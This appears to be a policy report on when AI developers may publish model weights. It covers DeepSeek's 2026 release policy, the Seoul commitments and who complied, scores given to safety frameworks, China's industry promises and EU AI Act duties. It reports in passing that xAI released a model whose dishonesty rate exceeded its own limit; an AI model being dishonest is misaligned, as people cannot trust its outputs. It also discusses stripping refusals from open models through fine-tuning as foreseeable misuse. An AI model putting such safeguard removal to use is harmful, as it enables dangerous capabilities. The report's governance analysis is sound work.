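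The ethics committee is the main check on the decision. It has a chair and two vice-chairs, and according to 刘 its members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Several of them will have worked on the model or will have to sell it, so they know it well but also have strong reasons to want it released. The published accounts don't mention any power for invited outside experts to block a release.

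DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose model it releases, so outsiders will see part of the committee's reasoning. According to 程, the card must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including outside ones) and give reasons for the release decision. This goes well beyond what Alibaba had ready when it launched Qwen3.8-Max. Readers could compare the reasons for different releases, and researchers could repeat the tests, but only after the weights were public.

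### Would DeepSeek test what an attacker can build?

DeepSeek promised to test models intended for download without service-layer safeguards in place. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of xAI's 2025 framework, but accounts differ on how widely the promise applies. 刘 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) report that every open-weight candidate must undergo such tests, while 程 and IT之家 list a test without guardrails among the conditions for L2.

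Both could be right if the L2 test is more demanding, for example because DeepSeek also removes the model's refusals. The reporters may also have summarised a single requirement in different ways. The detailed accounts do not mention retraining the model for harmful tasks, so it is unclear whether the policy includes an adversarial fine-tuning test.

This matters a lot because of the second question in DeepSeek's evaluation. Distinguishing what a model can do from what it tends to do makes sense for a hosted service, where the company controls the model's training and instructions, but anyone who downloads the weights can change the model's tendencies. When DeepSeek decides whether to publish weights, it should give little credit to good tendencies unless it has tried to train them away.

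The same applies to the safety margin. Suppose DeepSeek sets a red line at 60 on a biology test and its model scores 45 without service filters. The model is 15 points below the line, but if a few weeks of retraining would add 20, there is no safety margin. To find out whether retraining would add that much, DeepSeek would need to do it or have someone else do it.

Some of the policy's safeguards would still work after a model is released. DeepSeek says it reviews and filters training data from the start, although the published accounts don't list the topics it removes. For L2 models, it prefers measures that remain effective after release. It also promises to follow news and research about its released models and to take reports from the public, which could help it improve the next model.

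DeepSeek also relies partly on licences. According to 程, its licences and acceptable-use terms cover all the harms named in the policy. But R1's MIT licence has no condition about harmful use, so DeepSeek would have to add separate terms or choose another licence for future models.

### Why DeepSeek still wants to publish weights

DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights in the same document. It argues that they speed up research and economic innovation, let outsiders check how a model behaves, and allow organisations to keep data under local control. It also argues that defenders can adapt open models to their needs, and that this makes society less dependent on a few closed systems that might fail.

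The last argument is the most relevant to dangerous models but, like Mistral's case for independence, it is a stronger argument for giving particular users access than for giving everyone access at once. The policy allows DeepSeek to release an L2 model in stages, so it could give defenders the model several months before everyone else. Z.ai gave defenders two weeks with GLM-5.3. However, the policy only requires DeepSeek to consider giving defenders early access.

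Openness has also helped DeepSeek's business. Inc. Russia describes it as a key reason for the company's popularity and one of its main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, which they cannot do with Claude. If DeepSeek withheld an L3 model, it would lose some of that advantage but could earn more from hosted access, so its motive would be as hard to judge as Alibaba's was with Qwen4-Max. The motive would be easier to judge if DeepSeek published an explanation naming the risk area and the test result.

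The first Chinese reports on the policy quoted no outside experts, so their judgements are the reporters' own. 程 was broadly favourable and described the policy as an attempt to control risks before release, but asked whether DeepSeek would keep running tests without guardrails and how it would quantify the safety margin. 刘 doubted that companies in such a competitive industry would strictly follow their own promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

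No release has yet tested the policy. In the first days after publishing it, DeepSeek had not named any model it would withhold. Its next flagship is likely to be the first test. V4 Pro was already close to the leading models at finding software flaws, so a stronger successor would probably reach L2 or L3 for hacking.

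## What did the Seoul commitments ask of developers that publish weights, and who complied?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), but not DeepSeek, promised to publish a policy on severe risks by February 2025. None of the three appears to have published a finished policy by then. The promise comes close to a release criterion, although its text does not mention open weights.

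### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments with sixteen companies as signatories. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

In its framework, the company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced. It also had to explain how it chose them, give examples of situations that would cross them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. It would keep developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay under the thresholds. If no safeguard could achieve that, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

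Under the commitments, companies could base a threshold on a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. In every case, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". xAI's 2025 limit, under which Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, roughly meets this standard. The risk tiers in xAI's 2026 framework are undefined, so people outside the company, at least, cannot tell whether a threshold has been breached.

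A company that kept all these promises would have answered most of the six questions for a release criterion. The commitments are weaker on testing. Signatories agreed to red-team their models (attack them to find faults), but not to retrain them for harmful tasks first. They also did not have to choose a baseline, so one company could compare its model with other AI models and another with a world without AI models.

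Signatories could keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They could also change their approach if they explained the change publicly. Neither exception excuses a company from publishing a framework, but the commitments include no penalty and no body to check compliance.

### Does "deploy" include publishing weights?

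The commitments mention weights twice, both times as something to protect. The summary in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, also mentions them only in that way. The companies promised to secure "unreleased" weights, so the drafters evidently knew that some developers release theirs, but they set no specific condition for doing so. One possible reason is that the existing policies they could draw on came from companies that host their best systems rather than release their weights. METR noted in August 2024 that three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before Seoul.

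The drafters also left "deploy" undefined, but the better reading is that it includes publishing weights. On a narrower reading, a company deploys a model only when it runs the model for users. Someone who downloads the weights would then be the deployer, and the company would have promised nothing about the release. It could find a model too dangerous for its own website and publish the weights the same day without breaking its commitments. It is hard to believe that either government wanted that.

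On that reading, the commitments are harder to meet for open weights than for a hosted service. Companies agreed to consider how well their safeguards work against "foreseeable use and misuse", and stripping refusals from open models is foreseeable because people do it routinely. Companies must also judge that the risk would stay below their thresholds. A company that hosts its model can revisit that judgement regularly and withdraw the model if necessary. It can't withdraw published weights, so its judgement has to be right about the tools and training methods people will apply to them years later.

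The Seoul commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this excludes any model that trails the leaders, as most open models do. Grok 2.5 was already outdated when xAI published its weights, so xAI could argue that the commitments did not cover the release. Mistral could argue the same about many of its models.

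Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a harder case because it roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but not at exploiting them. The commitments don't make clear whether a model has to match the leading models overall or only in one dangerous skill. If the standard is overall performance, a developer could publish an exceptionally good hacking model without the commitments applying, as long as it was mediocre at everything else.

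### Who signed

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. The British government added more names three days before the Paris summit, according to the update history of its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the newcomers as the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Magic, a Californian startup.

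Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a copy from December 2025, covers all twenty, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent are not among them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also records that Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed.

Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the commitments approached some Chinese companies about joining before the Seoul summit. He cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they weren't interested, but he does not name the companies or give their reasons.

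### Who published a framework

According to METR, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a policy on severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi.

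The table covers signatories known for publishing weights, with Alibaba and DeepSeek for comparison. For xAI, Meta, G42, Cohere and Nvidia, the entries on halting deployment come from METR's December 2025 comparison of the twelve frameworks.

| Developer | Signed | Framework published | Condition for halting deployment | Clause on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | May 2024 | August 2025 (draft in February) | Yes | None |
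| Mistral | May 2024 | None established | None established | None established |
| Z.ai (as Zhipu) | May 2024 | November 2026, with Concordia AI | Yes, as advice | Yes, as advice |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None established | None established | None established |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | None established | None established |
| TII | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | None established | None established |
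| Meta | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Yes | None established |
| G42 | May 2024 | By March 2025 | Yes | None established |
| Cohere | May 2024 | By March 2025 | No | None established |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | Between March and December 2025 | No | None established |
| Alibaba | No | None established | None established | None established |
| DeepSeek | No | 3 December 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Five of the six companies without a framework, all but Inflection, have published model weights. Meta, G42, Cohere and Nvidia also publish weights and did produce frameworks, so openness can't be the whole explanation for the missing ones. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only three days before the deadline, which is a fair excuse for missing it in February 2025 but not for having no framework ten months later. Nvidia joined at the same time and was still listed without a framework in the March 2025 copy of METR's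 *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but it had published one by December.

Some developers published frameworks that did not fully meet the Seoul commitments. Meta presents its framework as fulfilling them, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, but the Midas Project judged in February 2025 that Meta, like most of the original sixteen signatories, had not met every part. Cohere and Nvidia fell short more clearly. METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment in their frameworks, and those were the main things developers had agreed to include.

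Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its "critical" threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk. This would also rule out publishing the weights, so a framework can limit open releases without a clause specifically about them. This is harder with less dangerous models, which a company might reasonably host without publishing the weights. METR's comparison has no separate category for that choice.

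METR also checked which companies had committed to testing models in a way that brings out their full abilities. Of the five companies in the table whose frameworks it compared, only Meta and G42 had. Such testing matters more for models released as weights than for hosted ones, because people who download a model can spend months finding ways to draw out more of its abilities.

Z.ai took the longest of the companies that eventually published something. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework. The document Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI came out that November, 21 months after the deadline. It covers open weights more fully than the Seoul commitments called for, but only as general advice. The signatories had promised to set thresholds for their own models, and as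 far as its public statements show, Z.ai has not yet adopted the advice as binding policy.

### xAI's draft and the deadline it set itself

xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft, in which it wrote that it would publish a revised version within three months. May 2025 passed without one. The finished framework appeared on 20 August, about six months after the draft and fifteen months after xAI signed the commitments.

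In the meantime, xAI launched Grok 4 in July. The draft probably did not cover that model, because xAI expected to apply the policy only to models it had not yet begun to develop, and Grok 4 was already in training. xAI therefore seems to have launched its new flagship with no framework in force for it, more than a year after Seoul.

Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They add that Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds in the draft, and that xAI then left those thresholds out of the August version. xAI may have removed them because its model had exceeded them. But it had presented the numbers as examples from the beginning, and it may have decided they were too low to be useful. Companies promised in Seoul to give reasons when they changed their approach, which would address this kind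 of doubt.

xAI's own view of its compliance was much more favourable. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded xAI's framework as published and "substantially implemented", the same status as Anthropic's. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, took this from xAI's answer to a survey. Less than three months earlier, xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate well above the limit in the framework.

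### How outsiders scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They turned those practices into 65 weighted criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- identifying risks, including ones nobody has listed yet
- analysing them, which includes setting a maximum acceptable risk and measurable thresholds
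- treating them, through security, safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe
- governing the process, through clear responsibilities, audits and openness

Researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving 0% if the company had not mentioned the matter. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores for the governance criteria and another for the rest, and two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

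| Company | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

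xAI's overall score is just below the median, but the average hides an odd pattern. xAI did better than most at identifying and analysing risks, and came second only to Meta at describing how a model might contribute to a disaster. It then scored 5% for treating risks, the lowest of the twelve. The August 2025 framework, in other words, gives a fairly good account of what could go wrong and a poor one of what xAI would do about it.

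As a group, the companies did worst at analysing risks, the part closest to the central Seoul promise. A framework that combined the best work of all twelve companies on every criterion would score only 28% on risk analysis, compared with 75% on governance. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words like "severe" without a measurable condition, so outsiders could not tell when a model had exceeded the limit.

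The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues describe it as aspirational, and nuclear power companies have had decades to develop their methods. They also graded only the documents, so a careless company could score well by promising a lot, and a careful one that writes little would score badly. They did not judge whether thresholds were sensible, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

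The scores are also limited as a measure of open-weight developers, because a company could earn marks for protecting weights from theft and then publish the same weights. The study leaves out Mistral and Zhipu because they had not produced the frameworks they had promised, so the scores don't reflect their failure to comply.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. On safety frameworks, Meta received a C-, xAI a D, Alibaba and Z.ai a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all failed overall, and Mistral ranked last.

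The small differences between these grades don't mean much. None of the four lowest-graded companies had published a full framework yet, but two received a D- and two an F. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment, but DeepSeek operates in the same environment as Alibaba and Z.ai. The difference may arise because the experts chose their own weightings and the institute averaged their grades. The grades also predate DeepSeek's policy and Z.ai's joint framework, so they are out of date for both companies.

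The index and METR's comparison appear to disagree about xAI because they assess different things. METR's comparison records whether a company's framework has conditions for halting deployment, and xAI's does. The institute examined whether xAI's condition has any effect and found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 supports that finding.

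### The Chinese industry's own commitments

In December 2024, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among seventeen Chinese companies that signed a different set of promises, the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. The list in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) also includes Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax (under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu). Moonshot was not among these first signatories.

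Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the language is identical. The two differ most on the points that matter for publishing weights:

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Not mentioned | "Appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
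| Testing | Before deployment, for severe threats | Before release or update, mainly for reliability |
| If a model fails | Do not develop or deploy it | No consequence stated |
| Publication | A framework by February 2025 | Disclosure of safety measures, with no set document or date |

The Chinese signatories made a promise about open models that the Seoul signatories did not, but it is vague. One company could meet it by retraining a model for harmful tasks and measuring the result, and another by adding a warning to the documentation.

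The testing clause is more useful because "release" plainly covers publishing weights and "deploy" may not. But the companies agreed to prioritize testing general abilities such as reasoning, and performance in fields such as healthcare and finance. A hospital would want those tests, though they wouldn't show whether a model could help someone attack the hospital's network. A company that discovered a serious danger could also publish the weights anyway without breaking its promise.

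Singer suggests that China left out red lines because they might have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. The alliance moved slightly closer to the Seoul commitments in July 2025, when CAICT, the government research institute that leads the work, presented an expanded version of its text in Shanghai (reprinted by the Chinese security news site Secrss, 2025). Under it, companies would also assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and guard against misuse in high-risk situations. The new version kept the same clause on open source and still contained no rule for withholding a model.

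CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the promises into practice. Progress on disclosure seems to have been slow. Alibaba had promised to inform the public of potential risks, but it had no model card ready when it launched Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. This may not have been a breach, since the commitments also allow companies to disclose risks through a service agreement.

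These promises may still matter more than their wording suggests. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, so companies that ignore their promises risk displeasing officials who can regulate them. Singer also points out that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations laid the groundwork for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. DeepSeek took two years to specify which safety measures it considered appropriate for open weights. Alibaba and Tencent, which made the same promise, do not appear to have published an equivalent policy.

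## What does the EU AI Act require of open models from Mistral, xAI and Chinese labs?

The EU's AI Act is binding and enforced with fines, unlike the Seoul commitments, which carry no penalty. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever it is based, and publishing weights for download counts as offering the model. Most developers of open models have obligations only on copyright and training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, even if they release those models under an open licence.

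The Act has no separate test for publishing weights, though the voluntary Code of Practice comes close to one. Mistral and xAI have signed the relevant chapter, but none of the large Chinese developers had by September 2026.

### What an open licence excuses

The Act leaves many terms open, and most of the detail is in the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations) and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters takes about that much computation, so even small open models often qualify.

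Article 53 of the Act gives every developer of such a model four duties:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires the summary of training content to be "sufficiently detailed" and to follow the AI Office's template. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

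A free and open-source licence removes some of these duties, but only below the level of systemic risk:

| Duty | Ordinary model, other licence | Ordinary model, free and open-source | Model with systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
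| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

The Commission justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that open models benefit research and growth. It also reasons that a developer has already been transparent if it publishes the weights and explains the model's architecture and use. That argument doesn't extend to copyright, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

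It also doesn't extend to severe risks, because letting outsiders inspect a dangerous open model doesn't by itself make the model less dangerous. Article 51 therefore sets a separate category for models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and Article 55 adds duties for their developers. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, includes adversarial testing among these duties. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for this category, which may be before training ends.

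### Do DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok licences qualify?

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The developer may require credit, or require people to share altered versions on the same terms. It may also ban dangerous uses, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups of users.

The MIT licence on DeepSeek's R1 easily qualifies for the exemption, since its main condition is that users keep the copyright and licence notices. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, but the Commission accepts paid services alongside a free model as long as nobody has to buy them. The company could probably add terms against harmful use, as its December 2026 policy implies, without losing the exemption.

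Mistral Large 3 passes for similar reasons. Its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use, and customers can run the model themselves or pay Mistral to host it. Mistral Large 2 would fail, because Mistral published those weights only for research and other non-commercial purposes.

Grok 2.5 also fails to qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, although anyone can download it. The licence's requirement to credit xAI would have been acceptable by itself, but its ban on training other large models has no safety purpose that the Commission would recognise. xAI must therefore provide the documentation that DeepSeek and Mistral can skip for their ordinary open models, and it must appoint an EU representative.

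Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. It requires some companies that sell access to the model to pass a security review if their revenue exceeds a threshold. The Commission rejects restrictions based on the number of users but allows reasonable security terms. Z.ai could argue that its review is a security measure, but revenue is a weak way to decide who needs one, because a small company can run a careless service as easily as a large one.

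### Which models cross the compute threshold?

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For many language models, developers can estimate the total with a short formula:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The six is an approximation. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the model is corrected during training.

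The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, is a mixture of experts. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time, so that is the appropriate number for the estimate. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters instead would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model far above it.

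For newer models, the active parameters are sometimes public when the number of training tokens is not. The formula can then be reversed to find how many tokens would take the model over the line:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24, below the threshold |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | None established | Crosses at about 14 trillion tokens |
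| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | None established | Crosses at about 34 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | None established | Crosses at about 34 trillion tokens |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | None established | Crosses at about 62 trillion tokens |

The entries for Large 2 and Qwen3.8-27B assume that both models are dense.

Thirty-four trillion tokens is a lot but plausible. The Commission's worked examples include two small, unnamed models trained on 36 trillion. If Large 4 or V4 Pro were trained on 36 trillion tokens, it would reach about 1.06 × 10^25 floating-point operations, just over the threshold.

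These estimates are probably low, because they cover only the first long stage of training. Developers must also count the computation used for later stages, including fine-tuning, and for generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including the samples they threw away. Mistral gave Large 4 three extra weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights, which could matter if the model was already close to the threshold of 10^25 operations. R1 was probably further below the threshold, since DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much computation on later training as on V3's first stage to reach it.

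A developer can also estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and the share of that speed in use. With the Commission's example figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 chips would take a little over three weeks to perform 10^25 operations. The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 10.4 × 10^24 and still have made an acceptable estimate.

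xAI says it trained Grok 3 with ten times as much computing power as Grok 2. If Grok 2 took more than 10^24 operations, which is likely for a leading model of 2024, Grok 3 is over the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If xAI keeps its promise to publish Grok 3's weights, it will probably be releasing a model in that category.

Training computation is only a proxy for capability. Qwen3.8-27B is among the strongest open-weight models, but it would have to be trained on an enormous amount of text to reach the Act's computation threshold for systemic risk. Distillation widens the gap between computation and capability, because a small model can acquire abilities from a larger one without the company having to count the computation used to train the larger one. The Commission can designate such models as systemic risks regardless of computation.

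The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or use other measures.

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. Mistral might argue this for Large 4, which trailed two open models on one measure of hacking ability. Mistral would have to supply the evidence, and its duties would continue while the Commission decided. It could not rely on the model's refusals, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the category. This rule is especially sensible for open weights, since downloaders can remove the safeguards.

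The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability, so a model may leave the category as closed labs' models improve. A model can similarly drop a tier under DeepSeek's policy.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last concerns only developers of models with systemic risk.

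In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI appeared separately because it had signed only the safety and security chapter. It must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

| Developer | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
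|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, Z.ai | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

Meta was not on the list either. Companies can sign at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so some may have joined since.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to obey the Act. The Commission expects it to explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories get a simpler relationship with the Commission, which may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

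### What the Code asks of a developer before release

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the official text, contains something close to a release criterion. Signatories promise to put a model on the market only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They must define measurable risk levels based on what the model can do, and leave a safety margin in case their tests are wrong or people get around the safeguards. If the risks are too high, they must reduce them and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

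The chapter always covers the four risks that xAI lists in its 2026 framework, including weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. They choose their own levels and margins, as DeepSeek does, but must justify them to the AI Office.

One provision that matters especially for open weights requires a signatory's safeguards to withstand "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", taking into account how the signatory releases the model. xAI probably took the phrase about release strategy in its June 2026 framework from this provision. Developers of downloadable models can meet the requirement mainly through measures that shape the weights themselves, such as filtering the training data.

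Testers must also be able to draw out as much of the model's capability as the people who might misuse it. The chapter lists fine-tuning as one way to do this, and requires access to the version with the fewest safeguards. In effect, these provisions require an adversarial fine-tuning test for any open model whose likely misusers could retrain it. Mistral published only a refusal test with Large 4. If the model has systemic risk, the company should have done considerably more testing, though it may have done so and sent the results to the AI Office without publishing them.

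The chapter also suggests staging access to a model by keeping its weights private at first. Signatories may need that time because they would normally have to let independent experts test the model, and the chapter gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations.

The reporting deadlines suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. A signatory must send the AI Office its report on a model by launch, but if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. This delay matters little for a hosted model, because the company can still withdraw it after the office reads the full report. But a company that publishes weights at launch could deliver its full report three weeks after losing control of them.

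Mistral's timetable for Large 4 would have avoided this problem. Mistral launched the API on 6 October 2026, so even a delayed report would have been due on 27 October, two days before the weights went online. But Mistral kept training the model between the API launch and the weights release, and the model's programming score rose sharply. Under the Code, a change that large would probably require a new assessment before the company offered the improved version. Mistral had to follow these steps only if Large 4 has systemic risk, which its public figures don't settle.

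People outside the Commission may see very little of this, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### When a better open model lifts a security duty

Signatories also promise to protect their models from theft, with measures such as encryption, access controls and checks on staff. The Code exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with publicly available weights, so the release of a strong enough open model frees owners of weaker private models from this commitment.

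The exception is based on marginal risk. If criminals can freely download a better model, they gain little by stealing a worse one, so expensive security for the worse one would do little for the public. The exception covers only theft, so companies still have to test the weaker model, make it refuse harmful requests and report serious incidents. For the same reason, the duty to guard a model's weights ends once the developer publishes them.

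The Code does not specify whether a model must be inferior overall or in every dangerous skill for its developer to be exempt. For 23 days in October 2026, Mistral offered Large 4 while its weights were still private. The model trailed two open models on the Cyber Index but tied for first among open models on CyberGym-E2E. Mistral would have been exempt on the first measure but not on the second.

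The stricter reading, which compares each dangerous skill separately, is more convincing. Suppose a private model is mediocre at most tasks but better than any open model at designing pathogens. A thief would gain something new by stealing it, so the reason for the exception would not apply. Signatories are also expected to interpret the Code's terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading.

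Under the Code's definitions, the open model in the comparison must itself have systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3 would therefore not trigger the exception on the basis of its training compute alone, but a more capable successor could. The exception would apply even though DeepSeek has not signed the Code, and whether or not it tested the model properly before release. One company's decision to publish can therefore relax the commitment for every signatory with a weaker model. Those signatories would still have commercial reasons to guard their weights, so the practical effect may be modest.

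### How the Act reaches Chinese developers and European modifiers

If a Chinese company uploads a model's weights to a site such as Hugging Face, where Europeans can download them, the company rather than the site becomes the model's provider in the EU. This applies even if the company charges nothing, provided it is acting commercially.

The Act also applies if a Chinese company offers its model only in China and a European business builds it into a product for sale in the EU. The Chinese company then normally counts as the model's provider. If it has clearly excluded the EU market, the European business takes on the provider's duties instead. MiniMax's licence for its video model MiniMax-H3 bars use in the EU, so it may keep the company outside the Act as well as protecting it from copyright claims.

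Chinese developers of models with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the AI Office someone to contact. Developers of open models without systemic risk don't have to. The office can still write to DeepSeek in China about its training summary for V3, but DeepSeek may have nobody in Europe to answer.

European companies can alter these models a great deal without becoming providers themselves. The Commission's usual test is whether the alteration takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose a company in Berlin retrains DeepSeek-V3 on one billion tokens:

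6 × 37 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10^20

A third of V3's original total is 1.1 × 10^24, about 5,000 times as much. The company would have to train the model on nearly five trillion tokens to reach it.

If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, it must use a fixed limit of a third of 10^23 FLOP for ordinary models or a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. For an ordinary model with V3's active size, the company would reach the limit after training on 150 billion tokens. A developer's secrecy about its training could therefore create extra duties for its European customers.

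The test is weak because it measures only how much computation a modification uses. Removing a model's refusals takes very little, so someone who does this to a dangerous model and uploads the result falls far below the limit. The Commission's underlying principle is broader. It covers any change that significantly alters a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing refusals could well do that.

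The Commission transfers responsibility to whoever makes a very large alteration to a model, partly because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effect on risk. But the developer can foresee that people will strip out refusals, so by the same reasoning it should plan for that in its own assessment instead of leaving the risk to whoever does it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

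The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, testing models, ordering changes and imposing fines. Amendments postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

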